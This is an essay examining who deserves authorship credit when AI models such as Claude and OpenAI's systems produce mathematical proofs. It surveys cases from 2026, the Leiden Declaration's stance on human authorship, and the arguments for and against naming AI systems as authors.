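Before a conventional program can help, someone has to put the problem into a form the program can handle. Appel and Haken did this for the four-color theorem by reducing it to a finite list of arrangements. People argued for years about whether a proof too long for anyone to read through was really a proof, but they had little reason to dispute whose proof it was, because the people named on the paper had supplied the strategy and the methods of checking.

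A more recent example is Keller's conjecture, which states that if identical cubes fill space without gaps, at least two of them must share a complete face. Settling the last open case, in seven dimensions, took four months of programming and half an hour of computation on a computer cluster. Marijn Heule, one of the four human authors, told TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, that the quality of the translation into a computer search "typically makes or breaks" the attempt. He credited their success to his colleague John Mackey's decades of experience with the problem.

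Language models can now do this part of the work. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) reports that Claude generated the mathematical ideas, the proofs and the code for checking them. The author chose the problems, decided when to give up on one, ran the computations and caught a substantial number of errors. If Appel and Haken had divided the work this way, the computer would have supplied the strategy that earned them authorship.

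Language models are less novel when it comes to choosing the question. A program called TxGraffiti has been producing conjectures for about ten years. According to *In Reverie Together* (2025), long-term collaborators have looked for proofs or counterexamples for dozens of them, and probably hundreds. Mathematicians also helped shape the program's criteria for relevance, so it doesn't work independently of them. Still, conventional software can produce a question for people to answer, while most people who use a language model for mathematics start with a question of their own.

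Software moved gradually from carrying out plans to devising them. Liu describes an intermediate generation of systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a trained model selects the next step to try. These systems search a narrow space fixed by people, and another program checks every candidate. Liu thinks later systems differ in nature from these, but calls the line between clever search and real intelligence debatable. Mathematicians can decide authorship without settling what intelligence is. They can ask who came up with the approach that worked, as they already do about each other.

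### Reliability

Algebra systems make mistakes too. Quanta Magazine reported in 2013 that users had found bugs in Mathematica, Maple and Magma, another algebra package. All three are closed source, so users can't inspect the code. The number theorist Jon Hanke objected that when Magma gives him an answer, he has to trust it. Programs that mathematicians write themselves can be wrong too. Constantin Teleman, a mathematician at Berkeley, recalled that physicists in the 1990s had predicted an answer to a question about higher-dimensional surfaces, and that mathematicians wrote a program that seemed to refute it. The program had a mistake, and the physicists were right.

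Journals have also long had difficulty with unreliable code. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. His proof had about 300 pages of text and an estimated 50,000 lines of code. Four years after he submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the referees reported that they had been unable to verify the code. The journal published an abridged version in 2005 based on the written part. Its editors later decided to accept papers with code that a single referee could not easily check, but to "make no claim about the code being correct". The trouble with the code never raised the question of who the author was.

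Language models probably still make more mistakes than an established algebra system does on a calculation it was designed for. Liu reports that OSVerify, a proof-checking system from Liu's own line of work, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that the company's model had overlooked. Liu picked these cases to show what the system can do, so they don't give an error rate. If Maple is only a tool, making more mistakes than Maple doesn't qualify a language model for authorship.

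External checking can also close the gap in reliability. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), the proof assistant Lean checked every mathematical claim that a team of Claude agents produced. A model's proof that passes such a check is more certain than Hales's original code was, and Hales himself turned to formal verification after his experience with the referees.

### How to cite software

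A proper citation gives the program's name, version and developer, and the text explains what the authors used it for. The version matters because developers fix bugs and change algorithms, so a later release may give a different answer. Authors who write their own code should make the code and its input available, ideally in a permanent archive. If the program uses random numbers, they should also record the seed, the starting value that lets others reproduce the sequence.

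McCune did most of this in 1996. He posted the proofs and the input files. The files specify the version of EQP, the equations it started from and the limits on the search, so anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the run in about a week. *Vertex-Minimal Paper Tori* (2025), a paper about folding doughnut-shaped surfaces out of flat triangles, links to the code for both of its main theorems. Its important calculations all use exact whole-number arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors.

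In practice, mathematicians have not always been so careful. David Bailey, a specialist in experimental mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that researchers often play down the computational side of their work when they submit papers, possibly to avoid friction. Developers can then miss out on the credit that a software citation would give them. Hanke wrote open-source software and used it to prove a theorem, but said the software counted for nothing in a pre-tenure review. He later left academia for finance. Bui-Thanh appeals to the accepted custom of citing software, but many people neglect it.

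The same form of citation works badly for language models. *Vertex-Minimal Paper Tori* names ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 and singles out an expression for a denominator that ChatGPT-5 found "on its own" and that the author might not have found. A reader can download the paper's code and run it again, but the same prompt may not produce that expression a second time, and companies retire old models. A reader therefore learns much less from a name and version number than they would for Maple. This is a better argument for Bui-Thanh's "detailed specification of contributions" than his comparison with human assistants, because it doesn't depend on whether the model is like a person. The argument is weaker when the model contributes a complete proof, because readers can check a proof, as they can a certificate, however it was produced.

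### Models that use algebra systems

Bui-Thanh recommends using language models to explore strategies and computer algebra systems to check the results, but increasingly the model does both. Carbone describes how a model, when asked for an integral, may write a short program, run it using the Python algebra library SymPy, and report the answer. ChatGPT can also send calculations to WolframAlpha, an online service from the makers of Mathematica. When a model uses SymPy, the algebra is as dependable as SymPy's, but the model may have misinterpreted the question and given SymPy the wrong integral.

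This makes it harder to sort the help behind a paper into two kinds. *New Directions in Irrationality* (2026) reports that AI tools helped write code for symbolic-computation software, contributed to technical parts of several proofs, and helped check the two main theorems in Lean. They worked through conventional software when coding and checking, but for the proofs they supplied mathematics of their own, which the authors then reconstructed and wrote out in full.

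The University of Oxford's *GenAI PGR declaration examples* includes a sample declaration for doctoral students that separates generative AI from standard software, such as spelling and code checkers, on the grounds that the standard tools don't generate "substantive mathematical content". This test is more useful than determinism, but it doesn't clearly make Maple a standard tool, because an integral that a thesis depends on is substantive content regardless of which program computed it.

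The difference between language models and algebra systems that matters most for credit is that a language model can take a problem in ordinary language and come up with the approach. Both kinds of software can use randomness and produce surprising results, and a difference in reliability would favor Maple. Coming up with the approach is the kind of contribution that earns a person a place on the byline, but a language model can't answer for the paper any more than Maple can. *AI with Authority* seems to reflect both points, since its statement of author contributions calls the Claude agents "instruments" and its acknowledgments describe the work as a "collaboration" with Claude.

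## Who is named when an AI finds the proof

In 2026 several groups published proofs that AI models had found, and had to decide whose name to put on them. OpenAI used its own name. A mathematician working with Google DeepMind signed a paper alone, although an AI agent had produced all of its mathematics. Anthropic called one manuscript "Claude's paper". The groups had no settled custom to follow, so their choices mostly reflect what each thought a byline was for.

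### A company as the author

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős arranged the points in a grid and got *n* raised to a power such pairs, where the power is slightly above 1 and shrinks toward 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an unreleased model had found arrangements for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that the power can be 1.014.

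The only author of OpenAI's technical paper is "OpenAI", and other people cite it that way. Morrison does so in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, part of a collection of problems for Lean. William Gasarch wrote in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that Lijie Chen had used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the proof. He added in a comment that perhaps the three should have been authors.

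Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, disagreed. He replied that the whole company had achieved the result, because so much goes into creating a model that can produce it, and that it was inappropriate to single out "humans at the end of the funnel." Gasarch deferred to him. Bubeck's reason resembles the case for crediting McCune with EQP's proof, since in both cases the people who built the program also ran it. But McCune wrote EQP's rules himself, whereas OpenAI describes its model as general-purpose and says nobody had aimed it at this problem. Many of the people who worked on the model may never have thought about unit distances.

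Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, sided with Bubeck about this paper. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, he compares it to the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson. That paper's byline reads only "ATLAS Collaboration", and it lists nearly three thousand authors at the end. Fortnow thinks that if OpenAI formally publishes its paper, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model, with at least one corresponding author to handle legal matters. He would leave out the mathematicians whose work went into the training data, because authors cite the people they rely on.

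OpenAI's paper has no such list. Bubeck said too many people contributed to single out three, but that is an argument for naming more people. One commenter on Fortnow's post said OpenAI could have listed them all and that its reason for not doing so was "purely deceptive marketing pre-IPO".

A commenter on Gasarch's post expanded on this objection, arguing that a byline without people hides a lot of human work because companies try many prompts and adjust their systems after failures. Another reader replied that OpenAI describes the solution as completely automated, and that the paper includes the prompt, which an AI wrote and which asks the model to prove or disprove the conjecture. According to its announcement, OpenAI also tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems. So people chose the problems and picked out the success, but that is much less than steering the proof. The objection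 about motive is harder to assess. OpenAI also signed the web announcement "OpenAI", so the byline may just be house style. Still, a paper naming three mathematicians would have been a weaker advertisement for the model.

Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper to explain the proof, at OpenAI's request according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues attribute the theorem to "an internal model at OpenAI" and give a simplified version of its argument. They also credit Sawin, one of the nine, with an idea he had after reading the AI's proof, and in the middle of their own proof they thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference. The original paper has no people on its byline, but a footnote in *Remarks* explains that the model generated the mathematics in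 one attempt and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results from an internal model. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI objected to claiming human authorship for proofs its system had generated, but said "we take responsibility for their correctness". When mathematicians complained about missing citations, a spokesperson repeated this promise to Scientific American and said small updates would follow.

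The company soon had to keep such a promise. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. A company can clearly do this part of an author's job. But a reader who gets stuck on a step can't learn from the name "OpenAI" who, if anyone, could explain it. Readers of one proof could turn to the nine companion authors, but offering the same help for hundreds of proofs would take many more people.

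Companies also have an interest in which people are named as authors. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that in September the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused Bubeck of pushing to remove Levent Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge works for Anthropic. The accusation came during a dispute over credit for a result about the equations of fluid flow. If the accusation is true, the reason was unrelated to Alpöge's contribution.

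### "Claude's paper"

Soon after OpenAI's announcement in May, Anthropic published another disproof of the unit distance conjecture. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, separate copies of the model Claude Mythos worked on the problem, and one copy summarized their ideas and passed them to more copies. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, prepared the version that Anthropic published. One reader commented on Fortnow's post, "So now we have 'Claude' as an author :)".

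If the AI is named, it is not obvious what the name refers to. One model found the argument and another wrote it up, but "Claude" refers to both, and to every other model Anthropic has sold under that name. Zeilberger also used the name Shalosh B. Ekhad for many computers, but readers knew he was behind it.

Anthropic went further in August, after an unreleased version of Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The company repeatedly called the write-up "Claude's paper" in its announcement. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%.

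The announcement also names the people involved and describes what they did. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. After 650 ideas had failed, he told it to try again, and his later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman validated the paper, and the company published a note for experts with a shorter version of the proof. Eric Easley worked with Claude on a Lean version. Outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper at short notice.

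Readers learn much more from this than from OpenAI's byline. But Anthropic doesn't say which of these people would be responsible for a mistake. Claude made the revisions when the paper needed a clearer proof and more historical context.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's own results with Claude show how quickly credit can shift toward the model. In July he announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old statement about polynomials, was false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* credits the A.I. in its title, but the article describes Alpöge as someone who "used" Claude Fable 5 to approach the problem, the verb one would choose for software.

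In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By his own account, Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

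He gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof concerns a weighted count of primes and their powers up to a number *X*, and it links many copies of a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, so the chain gets longer as *X* increases. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". If a person had made the suggestion, nobody would have hesitated to call them a coauthor.

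The proof has no conventional byline because Alpöge released it as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Other people have had to decide what to call it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts Alpöge first, while Mowshowitz puts Claude first. Rubinstein's order means very little, since mathematicians customarily list names alphabetically. In either order, a joint name in mathematics suggests two partners of similar standing, which may not be far from the truth here.

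Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes a later and much shorter version of the proof as the work of "Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude". He also wrote a 265-page guide to the original with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. So a single web page describes Claude as a partner in one work, one of a group in another, and one of three AI systems that helped write a third.

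### One human name

Google DeepMind's researchers kept AI off their bylines on principle. The clearest case began with a formula in arithmetic geometry, which combines number theory with the geometry of equations. Feng, Yun and Zhang (2026) proved the formula in *Arithmetic volumes of moduli stacks of Shtukas*, but it contains constants called eigenweights that they could calculate only in some cases. They had submitted one family of eigenweights, whose values they already knew, as a test problem for AI models. When a model eventually solved it, they preferred its solution to their own and put it in their paper.

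This encouraged the team to try the general problem on Aletheia, an agent in which one part proposes a proof, another looks for errors and a third makes revisions. A person prompted Aletheia once for each of three types of symmetry group, and each time it returned a fully correct solution. The solutions used methods from algebraic combinatorics that Feng, Yun and Zhang did not know.

The resulting paper has one author, Tony Feng, who also helped lead the Aletheia project. In the abstract of *Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality*, Feng (2026) is open about where the mathematics came from: "We document work of a (custom) AI Agent".

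According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the people who wrote up Aletheia's results held that only humans should be authors, even when the AI's contribution "would traditionally merit co-authorship". Their main reason was that authors are accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly. This is a wider commitment than OpenAI's promise about correctness.

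They applied the same rule to a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo. In a reversal of the usual roles, Aletheia supplied the strategy for the harder part of the paper and the two mathematicians worked out the details, sometimes keeping only the statement of a step and proving it themselves. Appel and Haken were naturally credited as authors of the four-color proof because the strategy was theirs, but under Google's rule an AI that supplies the strategy is mentioned in the text and not listed as an author.

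Feng therefore takes responsibility in the byline and gives credit in the abstract. Anyone who opens the paper can see both, but a reference list will carry only the byline, and someone who finds "Feng, 2026" in another article will assume that Feng worked out the eigenweights. OpenAI's byline causes less of this confusion, though readers learn less from it about whom to ask.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth put the credit in the title instead. His problem concerns a grid of *m* × *m* × *m* points whose three coordinates each run from 0 to *m* − 1. Three arrows lead from every point, each raising a different coordinate by 1, with *m* − 1 wrapping around to 0. Knuth wanted to divide all the arrows into three loops, each visiting every point once. He had done it for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every *m* from 4 to 16, but neither had a general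 method.

Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. After about an hour, on its thirty-first attempt, it produced a short program that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. To follow the first loop, one divides *i* + *j* + *k* by *m* and looks at the remainder:

- If the remainder is 0, raise *i* when *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *k*.
- If it is *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = 0, and otherwise raise *j*.
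- If it is anything in between, raise *k* when *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *j*.

With *m* = 3, the loop through 022 continues to 002, 000 and 001, and it returns to 022 after visiting all 27 points.

Knuth (2026) is the sole named author of *Claude's Cycles*, which tells this story. Stappers tested the program for odd *m* up to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works for every odd *m* above 1. He also proved that there are exactly 760 solutions of the same general kind, which he calls "Claude-like". The new mathematics in the paper was largely his own, so his byline is easier to justify than Feng's. We can infer little from it about whether AI should be an author, because Knuth also left off Stappers, who had posed the question to Claude, guided it through restarts and tested the answer.

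For even *m*, another of Knuth's friends, Ho Boon Suan, asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that a program from another OpenAI model always worked. GPT-5.4 Pro returned a 14-page paper that Ho did not have to edit. Knuth's reference list gives only a web address for the paper, as it does for several other files, so he did not have to name an author.

### Fortnow's thought experiments

OpenAI's unit distance result came from a model that only OpenAI could use. Fortnow asks what would happen if the company released the model and an outsider used it to settle another open problem, perhaps with a single prompt. He thinks the outsider should disclose what the model did but need not make OpenAI a coauthor, because "the model now becomes a tool when released".

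This fits the treatment of older software. McCune got the credit for a proof by his own program, while the makers of Maple get at most a citation. But a model can do the same work the day before its release and the day after, so the rule can't be based on how much the makers contributed. Release changes who chooses the problem and who can check the answer. Alpöge's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is an awkward case because he used a publicly available model but worked for the company that made it.

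Some mathematicians already treat released models as Fortnow suggests. *Weitzenbeock's theorem in arbitrary characteristic* (2026) describes ChatGPT and Qwen, a free model that runs on a laptop, as "research assistants" in a section on acknowledgments and AI. ChatGPT confirmed one error in an earlier proof and found another, and Qwen helped run computer experiments. The author wrote all the mathematics and takes full responsibility for it. The author had also given Qwen some extra training, and so was in a small way one of its makers.

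In Fortnow's next case, a professor and a student work on a paper by email and put in equal effort, so both should be authors. The professor then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper, but he thinks it would feel strange for the professor to publish it alone.

A sole byline feels strange because it would claim credit for ideas that the professor did not have. The professor had also assumed that a second person understood half of the argument, and now has to check that half alone. Doing so would allow the professor to take responsibility for the whole proof, and a clear account of ChatGPT's part would keep the sole byline from claiming too much credit.

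The student who relays ChatGPT's answers gets no credit, while the outsider who types one prompt into a released model apparently gets a paper. These outcomes are hard to reconcile if authorship depends on ideas, since neither person had them. But the outsider has been open about the model and is prepared to answer for the result. By that reasoning, a student who admitted using ChatGPT, checked every reply and could defend the argument would have a fair claim to stay on the paper.

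Fortnow also imagines an AI mathematician that reads papers and occasionally writes its own without being prompted. He says whoever built it is the author. He leaves open who the author would be if someone simply told an ordinary AI agent to go and be a research mathematician. One commenter on his post would always credit the person who gave the prompt. Another pointed out that an AI had written OpenAI's prompt, so the author would have to be whoever prompted that AI to write it.

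| Case (2026) | Who found the argument | Byline or nearest equivalent | Who took responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights, January | Aletheia | Tony Feng | Feng |
| *Claude's Cycles*, February | Claude, coached by Stappers | Donald Knuth, with Claude in the title | Knuth, who wrote the proof |
| Unit distance disproof, May | Unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI | OpenAI, as the named author |
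| Alternative disproof, May | Claude Mythos | "Claude", according to a blog comment | Anthropic, as publisher |
| Bound on zeta zeros, August | Unreleased Claude model | "Claude's paper" | Two Anthropic mathematicians validated it |
| Ten results, August | Unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI objected to human authorship | OpenAI, explicitly |
| 722 manuscripts, October | Internal OpenAI model | Posted by OpenAI | OpenAI, which withdrew three |
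| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude, after Alpöge set the direction | Lean code, announced by Alpöge "working with Claude" | Alpöge announced it, and others checked the code |

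## The case for naming AI as an author

The best-known statement against naming AI systems as authors is a recommendation in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, headed "Affirm the humanity of authorship". It says that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community", and that nobody should give them to automated systems. It adds that AI may obscure the collective human labor behind a result but does not replace it.

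The declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. About 60 people attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months on the text and published it on June 2, 2026. Its members included Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI. In Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ochigame said the group debated every point in detail and published only when everyone agreed.

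By the end of July more than 3,300 people had signed the Leiden Declaration, and its *Signatories* page later showed 4,443. Sorger (2026), the secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, announced the union's endorsement in a letter to colleagues. The Oxford Mathematical Institute lists the Isaac Newton Institute, a research center in Cambridge, as another endorser. Leiden University's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026) quotes a supportive editorial in *Nature*. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, endorsed the declaration in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia.

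In August the European Mathematical Society's executive committee decided not to endorse the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, because opinions differed widely, even within the committee, and because it wanted more attention given to the opportunities AI offers. The committee did not single out the authorship clause. Harris noted that as of July 31 no signatory had listed OpenAI or Anthropic as their affiliation.

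The number of signatures doesn't show how many people agree with this clause. Sorger told colleagues he didn't expect all of them to agree with every sentence. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, signed and praised several other points, but commented that it was "already (!) unrealistic to only allow human authorship". Harris later called authorship the declaration's first really controversial point, and said the working group had not expected this.

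### Equal credit for equal work

One argument against the clause is that a model should get the same credit as a person for the same contribution. Under the mathematical societies' codes, everyone who contributes significantly is entitled to be named as an author, and some models now contribute that much. Even the Google researchers who kept their agent Aletheia off bylines accepted that its work would traditionally have earned coauthorship. So a model deserves to be named unless something other than the size of its contribution disqualifies it.

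A reader of Harris's blog, Silicon Reckoner, argued that it would be illogical to deny authorship to an AI that proves a theorem by itself and writes an original paper about it. The reader pointed out that nobody applied the word "fall" to robots before robots existed, but whether a robot can fall is not a political choice. This comparison works if the question is only who produced the proof. But being an author is also a status with entitlements and duties, like being a trustee, and people choose who may hold such a status.

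Harris replied that nobody had suggested he pay his fare directly to the train that took him to Philadelphia, although the train did most of the work. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the machine is owed something. But he couldn't truthfully have said that he walked, and readers similarly want to know when an idea came from a model. Mathematicians can disclose this in an acknowledgment or a sentence in the abstract.

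People who contribute a lot to a paper can still decline to be named as authors. In one case in Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims* (2026), two professors prove a theorem, their student writes it up, and they leave their names off to help the student's career. In another, two famous mathematicians prove Alice's conjecture, and she prefers not to be a coauthor because she thinks it looks more impressive if they took up her problem without her. A model has no career at stake, so its user or developer would have to make this decision for it.

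Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI tools capable of doing research independently don't qualify for authorship, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. But a comment on Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* suggests that human authors could list an AI as a coauthor without giving it any responsibility, since they already have to answer for everything in the paper.

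This would change what a byline means, because readers could no longer assume that everyone on it had accepted responsibility. Oddly, if the AI did all the mathematics, someone who contributed none would have to join it on the byline just to answer for the paper, because the commenter accepts that an AI can't be the only author.

One could also treat people and machines equally by giving neither credit for work that AI can reproduce. Guo (2026) takes this approach in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, an essay on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI. Guo regards AI as a tool and, in judging a paper as a human contribution, would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go only to indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts or taking responsibility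 for the mathematics.

Under Guo's rule, a lemma that earned credit one month might earn none the next if a better model came out in between. Guo counts decisive observations as human input, but models make useful observations too, such as the unrequested remark that led to Bui-Thanh's improved bound. As standard tools get better at this, the rule will leave people with credit mainly for choosing problems, building theories and taking responsibility.

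### Whether a human byline is honest

OpenAI made a different argument in August 2026, when it announced ten new results. It said that attribution "should honestly reflect how a result was produced", and that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". In the same passage, it expressed deep respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration.

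The argument assumes that readers take a byline to mean that the people on it found the proof, and they generally do. The declaration itself refers to authors who "take credit for their discovery", and someone who merely asked a model for a proof has discovered very little. OpenAI estimated that the computation to find all ten results would cost about $2,000 at its own prices. If paying for a run like that could earn someone ten bylines, hiring committees would learn almost nothing about a person's mathematical ability from a byline.

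One answer is that authors can correct the impression elsewhere in the paper. Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. A clear account would keep the paper's readers from being misled but, as with Tony Feng's eigenweights paper, can't help people who see only the citation.

Giovanni Mongardi went further than OpenAI in a comment that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted in October. He argued that nobody can claim authorship of results that AI proves. Everyone condemns buying a finished paper, even if the buyer then rewrites it and learns what it says, but some people accept giving a known question to a language model, understanding the answer and writing it up. Mongardi thinks it would be impossible to distinguish the two practices.

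Someone who buys a paper has to hide the purchase, whereas someone who prompts a model can be open about it. But openness doesn't make the buyer an author, since readers would credit the colleague if someone announced that they had bought a proof from one. Mongardi's comparison of the two is therefore a strong reason not to credit the person who typed the prompt, at least when that person did nothing else that mattered. It helps less in deciding whom to credit instead, because the seller of a paper is a person and a model is not.

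OpenAI's argument also covers only proofs that an AI system generated entirely, and many papers combine human and AI work. Bui-Thanh found the question and the method for his quadrature paper himself, so naming him as an author misrepresented nobody, although readers also needed to know what Claude and ChatGPT had done. In such cases, honesty requires describing the AI's part but doesn't require removing anyone's name.

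Even where the argument applies, it only rules out certain names on the byline. OpenAI didn't ask anyone to call its model an author. The byline could carry the company's name, as it did on the unit distance paper, or a group could publish the proof with no author and a note about how it was produced.

One of the people who wrote the declaration criticized OpenAI's position in a private message that Harris quoted, calling it "very clever and extremely political" to say "we take all responsibility and no credit". The declaration treats credit and responsibility as belonging together, and OpenAI had separated them. Harris suspected that the company hoped one of its models would eventually win something like a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and didn't want the award to go to its engineers.

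OpenAI's modesty suits its business, because a company that sells a model benefits when the model gets credit for a famous theorem. "No credit" is therefore true only of its employees as individuals. But a commercial motive for crediting the model doesn't make the claim false, and neither Harris nor the person he quoted explained how a human byline on the ten papers would have been accurate.

Harris considers OpenAI's statement a direct contradiction of the declaration, but that depends on what counts as giving credit. Writing that a model generated a proof records where the proof came from, and a paper can do this without giving the model any reward or status. The clause doesn't specify who should get the credit instead. It refers to "collective human labor" and not to any particular person, so it would be strange to read it as an instruction to find a human name for every proof.

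A single byline may be too crude for AI-assisted mathematics. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines an AI system producing an apparent proof after hundreds or thousands of prompts, and asks who contributed what. In this example, someone chose the problem, designed the prompts, guided the search and selected the final argument, while the system generated the mathematical text. Trombetti, a professor in Naples, has been building a website where mathematicians can publicly examine, correct and attribute such results.

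### Theorems without owners

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a July 26, 2026 post on his blog, Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers questions whether theorems need to belong to anyone. He attended the Leiden conference but has not signed the declaration. He agrees with all of its recommendations for individual mathematicians except the one about the humanity of authorship, and he isn't sure what that one means.

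Gowers thinks AI may eventually solve many problems without human direction and explain the solutions well. People might then stop associating theorems with mathematicians, which he suggests could be no more of a problem than most stars having no name. He would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years, but he finds it hard to defend doing mathematics the slow way just because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys it.

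Gowers doesn't want to abolish credit. Suppose Person A gets a language model to solve an important open problem in one attempt, and Person B works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. He thinks Person B should get most of the credit, though this credit would be less like admiration for talent and more like gratitude to the writer of a beautiful textbook. Something similar happened with the unit distance problem, where the nine mathematicians who explained OpenAI's proof signed the companion paper.

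Gowers has a practical reason to reward explanation. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, he writes, the literature would survive but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer saw any point in spending years becoming experts. Gowers thinks mathematicians should try very hard to prevent this, and that to do so they will have to care less about who owns a result. He also admits that, when he is pessimistic, he wonders why AI couldn't eventually do Person B's job too.

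The comparison with stars leaves out the importance of ownership early in a career. Mathematicians get jobs largely on the strength of the theorems they have proved, while no astronomer needs a star named after them to get a job. Gowers is aware of this, but he isn't especially worried if AI disrupts hiring and funding, because he already thinks the system rewards a few people too generously, himself included, and neglects many whose work is less visible. Such disruption is easier to accept for someone with an established career than for someone looking for a first job.

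Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) point out in *AI and Mathematical Research* that someone can now publish a correct result without having understood it or contributed much to it. A published result alone is therefore no longer enough to establish authorship or assess a person's competence. They want papers to make each person's contributions and responsibilities as transparent as possible, and they think mathematicians should keep reviewing the criteria for authorship as research changes. But they list responsibility for correctness among the things people can't delegate, so they are not asking for AI authors when they call for a new idea of authorship.

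András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI but declined because they valued the process of running experiments themselves. He thinks people could still value a proof by a person as a human achievement, as they value handcrafted goods.

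Handmade furniture sells for more only if buyers can tell it from the factory kind. Likewise, if mathematicians want to go on admiring human proofs as human achievements, they need to know which proofs are human. A rule that put a person's name on every paper would make this harder unless the papers also explained what the AI did.

Later essays on Proofs and Prompts question the journal paper itself. Morris (2026), in *Let's stop writing papers…*, wants mathematicians to move away from writing journal papers and toward more varied work. Gubinelli (2026), in *A living scientific record*, objects that journals tie publication, review, selection and credit to a single event. He would keep original results connected to later reviews, comparisons and explanations. He also thinks the important work in mathematics is moving from establishing facts to turning them into concepts people can understand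 and share.

A record like Gubinelli's could name a model as the source of a result and credit people for everything that made the result useful. This would give Gowers's Person B a recognized place. It would also reduce the need for the byline to both reward people and record where the proof came from.

### No human author, or an AI author?

Gowers thinks no human should get credit for the solution to the unit distance problem, but he doesn't say that the AI was its author. Harris, in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, still describes him as thinking that AI should be eligible for authorship. One of Harris's readers saw no indication that Gowers would object to journals accepting papers only from humans.

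Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, hasn't signed the declaration either. Harris, who ran into him at the congress in Philadelphia, reports that Hales gave the authorship clause as one of his reasons, "on the same grounds as Gowers". According to Harris, both men regard an AI as the legitimate author of the unit distance result. This goes beyond what Gowers wrote, so it may also go beyond what Hales meant.

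"No human is the author" implies "the AI is the author" only if every theorem has an author. Mathematicians don't normally assume this. They call a result "folklore" when the experts all know it but nobody can say who proved it first, and they use such results without difficulty. Harris himself draws on an essay by the philosopher Michel Foucault to argue that authorship is a social convention. As one reader pointed out, Foucault's essay ends by imagining a culture in which texts circulate in "a pervasive anonymity".

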